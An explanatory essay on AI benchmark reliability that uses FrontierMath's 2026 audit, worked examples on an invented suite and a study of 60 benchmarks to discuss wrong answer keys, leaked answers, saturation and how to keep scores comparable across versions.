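Wrong answer keys make scores unreliable even when the weights and confidence intervals are sound. They are hardest to find in the hardest tier, where few people can check them. Epoch AI showed some research-level problems from its FrontierMath benchmark to winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at, which were outside his area. Terence Tao thought that, without an expert in the area, the only way to solve them soon would be for a graduate student in a related field to work with AI and algebra software. Two new annotators answered every GAIA question as a check, which is hardly possible for problems like these.

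Wrong answer keys for hard tasks are also difficult to spot from the results, because designers expect models to fail these tasks and so have no reason to recheck the key. On an easy task, a designer will suspect the key if every strong model gives the same answer and the key differs.

Sorting tasks by measured difficulty concentrates wrong keys in the hardest tier. Suppose 12 of the invented suite's keys (5%) are wrong, spread evenly over the tiers. Almost no model will match a wrong key, so these tasks will look extremely difficult. If the designers reassign tiers by fitted difficulty, all 12 will land in the new tier 3, which holds the 40 hardest tasks, and 30% of that tier will have wrong keys.

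### Eight wrong keys in tier 3

Suppose instead that 8 of the invented suite's 40 tier 3 tasks have wrong keys, and that no model ever matches a wrong key.

| Share of sound tasks the model can solve | Tasks marked correct | Tier 3 score | Failures caused by wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 20% | 8 of 32 |
| 50% | 16 | 40% | 8 of 24 |
| 75% | 24 | 60% | 8 of 16 |
| 100% | 32 | 80% | 8 of 8 |

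If 8 of the 40 answer keys in a tier are wrong, a perfect model scores 80% on that tier. Strong models would bunch together just below that score, and a reader might conclude that the last fifth of the tier was beyond current AI. Wrong keys also shrink real differences between models, so two models that can solve 20% and 45% of the sound tasks would score 16% and 36%. The average over all 240 tasks mostly hides the problem, since a perfect model would still score 96.7% if the other keys were correct.

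Based on the last column, experts could find wrong keys quickly by reading only the tasks that the best model failed. If that model can solve 75% of the sound tasks, they would read 16 tasks and find all eight wrong keys. They would have fewer tasks to read as models improve, but they would miss any wrong key where the model made the same mistake as the task's author.

### FrontierMath before its audit

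FrontierMath shows how long such errors can remain in a benchmark. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, after older sets such as MATH had stopped separating the best models. According to henry's 2026 report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it.

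The first three tiers of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* run from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to henry, Tier 1 is about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 matches later graduate study, and Tier 3 resembles the open-ended questions that doctoral students meet early on. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. Its contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer.

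The model can run Python and submits a short function that returns its answer, often a whole number. A program can therefore grade every answer without a judge, but the grades depend entirely on the answer key.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) pooled 127 runs of many models to estimate how much of Tiers 1–3 those models could solve. The best single run had solved 29% of the 290 private problems, but at least one run had solved 165 of them (57%). Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited repeat runs would solve less than 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, a cautious figure given its original estimate of 7%, and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach.

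Epoch AI picked ten problems that no run had solved and had GPT-5 try each one 100 more times. Every attempt failed, which Epoch AI took as a sign that more attempts would not uncover many more solvable problems. But every attempt would also fail if the answer key were wrong, however good the model is.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models on FrontierMath, according to henry, and Epoch AI began an audit. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review raised the figure to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the changes in the corrected version of 12 June 2026.

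| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 (41%) | 12 (24%) |
| Removed | 5 (2%) | 7 (14%) |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |

Errors were no more common in Tier 4, the hardest tier (38%), than in the other three (43%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain them. But Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems and only 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the lower tiers, probably because a research-level problem is much harder to repair when somebody has to work out the right answer.

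When the October 2025 estimate was made, 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved in at least one run. The audit later found that 57% of the problems in those tiers were sound. The match is partly coincidence, since models can sometimes reach the expected answer to a badly worded problem. Still, errors in the benchmark probably explain much of the models' apparent limit.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the corrected version of FrontierMath but all score higher. The invented example would predict this, because wrong answer keys lower every model's score and lower the strongest models' scores most. The errors therefore did little harm to people who used FrontierMath to choose between models, but they badly misled anyone who used it to judge how far AI was from research mathematics.

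### The saturation of Tier 4

When Epoch AI published Tier 4, it warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The scores since then come from Epoch AI, except for the first and the last.

| Model | When | Version | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | July 2025 | original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | original | 38% |
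| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | corrected | 97.6% |

The o4-mini figure comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and is consistent with solving 3 of the 48 private problems. henry puts the best launch score at about 5%. The Astra figure is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%.

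Scores rose 50 points between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, but part of that increase came from correcting the benchmark. If GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the faulty problems, it would have scored about 60% on the sound ones. Even then, more than half of the increase would have come from better models.

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, when Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The grader checks only the final answer, so it can't distinguish these approaches. At launch, models had solved three problems, each time relying on correct assumptions that they had not justified.

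A little earlier, the tiers had stopped ranking problems by how hard they were for models. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, although models in 2025 had solved a smaller share of the problems in each higher tier. The tiers may still describe the mathematics a problem requires, but they no longer predict where a strong model will fail.

### Errors in other suites

FrontierMath is unusual mainly because Epoch AI checked the whole set and published the result. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of benchmark saturation, found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 widely used benchmarks. These problems included wrong answers, ambiguous questions, overlap with training data and unstable test set-ups.

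In coding benchmarks, the equivalent of a wrong answer key is a test that rejects a correct program. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have such tests. Chen's personal blog, *State of Benchmarks*, describes a SWE-bench Verified task that mentions one fault, while the reference solution repairs five in more than 150 lines. Chen found that none of over 100 submissions solved it. In another task, the tests depend on a design decision that the description leaves out, so a model could repair the software sensibly and still fail.

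### Answers in training data and on the web

Leaked answers raise scores. A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or answers were in a model's training data. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom place contamination on a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution it has seen. Towards the other end, it combines published results and techniques in a way that can count as legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a particular solution lies. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute saturated scores both to better models and to test data that probably ended up in training, but scores alone can't separate the two causes.

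A model with a search engine can find a task's answer even if it never saw that answer in training. If a suite's designers publish its tasks and keys, the model can search for a question and find the key, or a log in which another agent solved the task. Suppose the answers to 8 of the invented suite's 40 tier 3 tasks are online, and a model that could solve 45% of the tier by itself finds and copies all 8. Its score rises to 56%. In a comparison of runs with and without tools, those extra 11 points would look like skill at using tools.

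A web page can help a model solve a problem without leaking the answer. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished and a mathematician may look up papers. In the October 2025 analysis, ChatGPT Agent, the only system with a search tool, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. Epoch AI expects search to help because some problems need obscure knowledge that the solver must adapt.

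A published paper can make a task easier without the task's author knowing. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. The model did what a good researcher would do, but the task no longer tested what its author intended.

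### Four defences and their gaps

Designers can keep tasks private. Epoch AI published only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected FrontierMath. In the original version, it also withheld some problems and solutions from OpenAI. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but solutions to only 237 of them, and it had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions.

This split allows a test for leaks. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of those that OpenAI had never received. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would produce. Such tests are weak because with so few problems, even a 30-point gap could be luck. If the invented suite's designers published half of its 240 tasks and held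 back the rest, a leak would have to raise scores on the published half by about 12 points before they could tell it from chance.

Keeping tasks private also makes their errors harder to find. Outsiders could not check FrontierMath's problems, and 19 months passed between its release and its correction. Private tasks also do not stay entirely private, because every run sends them to whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI ran one DeepSeek model through another company's servers for this reason.

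A harness can block sites that host the benchmark to stop models from looking up answers, but it will miss copies, translations and discussions elsewhere. A stricter option is to remove live web access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives models a collection of mathematics papers and a computer algebra system but no internet access. This prevents look-up during the test, but the answers can still reach later models through their training data, and the benchmark no longer tests live search.

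New tasks avoid both problems for a while. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on ten research problems at a time, then publishes the problems, the human and AI solutions, the reviewers' reports and the logs. In the third batch, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous batch. This is weak evidence of progress, because the 95% interval for seven successes in ten runs from 40% to 89%, and the new batch may have been easier. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the solutions from five systems, which few designers could arrange. For the invented suite, replacing tier 3 would take about 170 hours if questions were written as quickly as GAIA's and passed validation at the same rate. A newly written question may also have an answer that is already published, as the 2011 preprint shows.

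Reading the transcripts is the best way to catch a model looking up answers, because the log contains every search and every page the model opened. A program can first search the logs for the benchmark's name, its web address and exact phrases from the questions. People then read the matches, along with any transcript where a correct answer appears without the work needed to reach it. Reading doesn't help much with memorised answers, because a model that remembers an answer may write out a plausible derivation, and a model that solves a problem quickly may look as if it had remembered the answer.

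Comparing solution dates with a model's training cutoff helps rule out leaks that the other defences miss. No solution to any of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős was known in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one. For later models, Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before the model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. The benchmark will shrink as people and AI systems solve more of the problems.

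### What 60 benchmarks show about saturation

Even with a correct answer key and no leaked answers, a benchmark will not stay useful forever. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, language and answer format.

A benchmark is saturated only when the best models' scores are both close together and near the highest score anyone can reach. If the scores are only close together, the benchmark is stagnating, and better models may end the stagnation. Eight wrong answer keys in a tier of 40 questions could make saturation look like stagnation, or the reverse.

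Their index divides the gap between the top score and the fifth-best by the gap's standard error to get a ratio *R*, then calculates e^(−*R*²). The result is 1 if the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as they spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The index doesn't depend on how close the scores are to a ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would also count as highly saturated.

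Akhtar and colleagues make an unusual choice when calculating the standard error: they replace the number of questions with its square root, because a few benchmarks are enormous. For a benchmark with 400 questions, a top score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 84%, the index is 0.73 (high) with 20 as the effective number of questions, but 0.002 (very low) with all 400. The two versions rank the 60 benchmarks similarly by saturation (a correlation of 0.92), but they place only 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of five bands. The "nearly half" figure is therefore uncertain, although the ranking behind it is fairly reliable.

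| Property | What Akhtar and colleagues found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% saturated among those under two years old, 55% among those over five | The trend is not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks are less saturated | The index's formula contains the number of questions |
| Public or private tasks | No meaningful difference | Only 4 of the 60 are private |
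| Multiple choice or open answers | No meaningful difference | Graders vary widely among open formats |
| Expert curation | Less saturation at similar ages | Crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average |

According to the paper's abstract, expert curation extends a benchmark's life and public test data doesn't shorten it. But the paper compares public benchmarks with only four private ones, which is too few to reveal even a large advantage from keeping test data private. The evidence for expert curation is better but still thin. One of the paper's examples of a benchmark that has lasted is BIG-Bench Hard, on which the best models had passed 90% by early 2025. Either the top five scores on its leaderboard were still far apart or, more likely, the leaderboard was out of date. The paper acknowledges that leaderboard data has this weakness.

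When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, a benchmark's number of questions and age had the most consistent links with saturation. Designers can only address age by replacing tasks. Adding questions helps to separate models with similar scores, whichever formula is used, because it narrows the confidence intervals.

### When a tier saturates

Designers should find out whether the tier is saturated before changing anything. If the best models have stopped improving at 80%, experts should check the answer keys for the tasks that all of them fail. If the models score 97%, few failed tasks remain to check.

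Adding a harder tier keeps the old scores meaningful, but the new tasks are more expensive and their keys are harder to verify. The new tier also may not last. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was an extra tier, and it lasted 14 months.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that no new difficulty tier in the usual format will last. That format consists of text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts a few hours at most, and are easier for experts than for models. The article argues that new benchmarks must give up at least one of these properties. It cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted remarkably long but is now saturated. Benchmarks that combine tool use and reasoning already give up the text-only property when they ask for charts, and they could also include tasks that take days.

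Epoch AI's two newer sets use problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős takes 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and asks for a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Models get $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The benchmark can't rank those four, just as it couldn't rank models that all scored 100%. In extra attempts outside the official test, Astra solved three more problems, two of them in only one of three tries, which shows how much luck is involved. The total cost came to more than $220,000.

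Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the other set, Open Problems, which has four tiers based on how much mathematicians would care about a solution, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". These tiers don't predict difficulty, so they stay in order as models improve. A program checks each answer, and Epoch AI tests the program on similar problems with known solutions. It retires each problem once an AI system or a person solves it, and reports no percentages, because a second solution would not be a discovery. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution a model could submit, so even a perfect model could not finish the set.

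Retiring a whole tier is simpler. The invented suite's designers could drop tier 1 from the total once the best models solve nearly all of it, and keep 30 of its 120 tasks as an occasional check that new models haven't got worse at easy work. They could publish the other 90 so that outsiders can look for kinds of errors that may also occur in tier 3. If they want to keep using the tier, they can report how many of its tasks each model solves on every run.

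Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to write the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark before releasing it. For example, a 40-task tier might stop counting toward the total score once models from three developers have each solved at least 38 tasks. Setting the rules in advance also protects designers from suspicion that they retired a tier because of who was winning.

### Keeping scores comparable across versions

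Repairing a benchmark changes what its scores mean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* keeps the original results on a separate page, with a version number for each change. How to treat old results depends on the change.

| What changed | What to do with old results | What Epoch AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or faulty grader | Grade the saved answers again | Gave five model settings credit for a Tier 4 problem in January 2026 |
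| Wording of a task | Run every model again on that task | Re-ran only models above 10% on Tier 4, two of which solved it |
| Task removed | Recalculate old scores without it | Removed 12 problems in the corrected version |
| Harness or limits | Run the models again | Raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 and re-ran a selection of strong models |
| Task added | Run old models on it, or report old and new tasks separately | Gave Tier 4 its own score |

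Re-running only the stronger models saves money and can understate a weak model's score by at most one problem, which is two points on Tier 4. Unrecorded differences between runs can matter more. OpenAI's early FrontierMath scores covered 180 problems and Epoch AI's covered 290, in different harnesses, so the two sets of scores shouldn't appear in the same chart. Network errors can also lower scores. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, they affected 8 of the 48 problems and generally caused failures, so the published 2% may be too low.

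When a new version replaces some tasks, the fairest comparison uses only the tasks that both versions share. Suppose last year's model solved 24 of the invented suite's 40 tier 3 tasks (60%). The designers then replace ten of them, and this year's model solves 28 (70%). On the 30 shared tasks, last year's model solved 18 and this year's solved 19. Last year's model solved six of the ten old tasks and this year's solved nine of the ten new ones, so three of the four extra correct answers came from the replacement. The designers can find out whether the new tasks are easier by running last year's model on them, as long as its developer still offers it.

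Once a benchmark is retired, newer models are no longer tested on the same tasks as older ones. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts results from many benchmarks on a common capability scale, so that progress can still be tracked when any one of them is dropped. The scale is affected by faults in those benchmarks and by developers tuning models to do well on particular tests.
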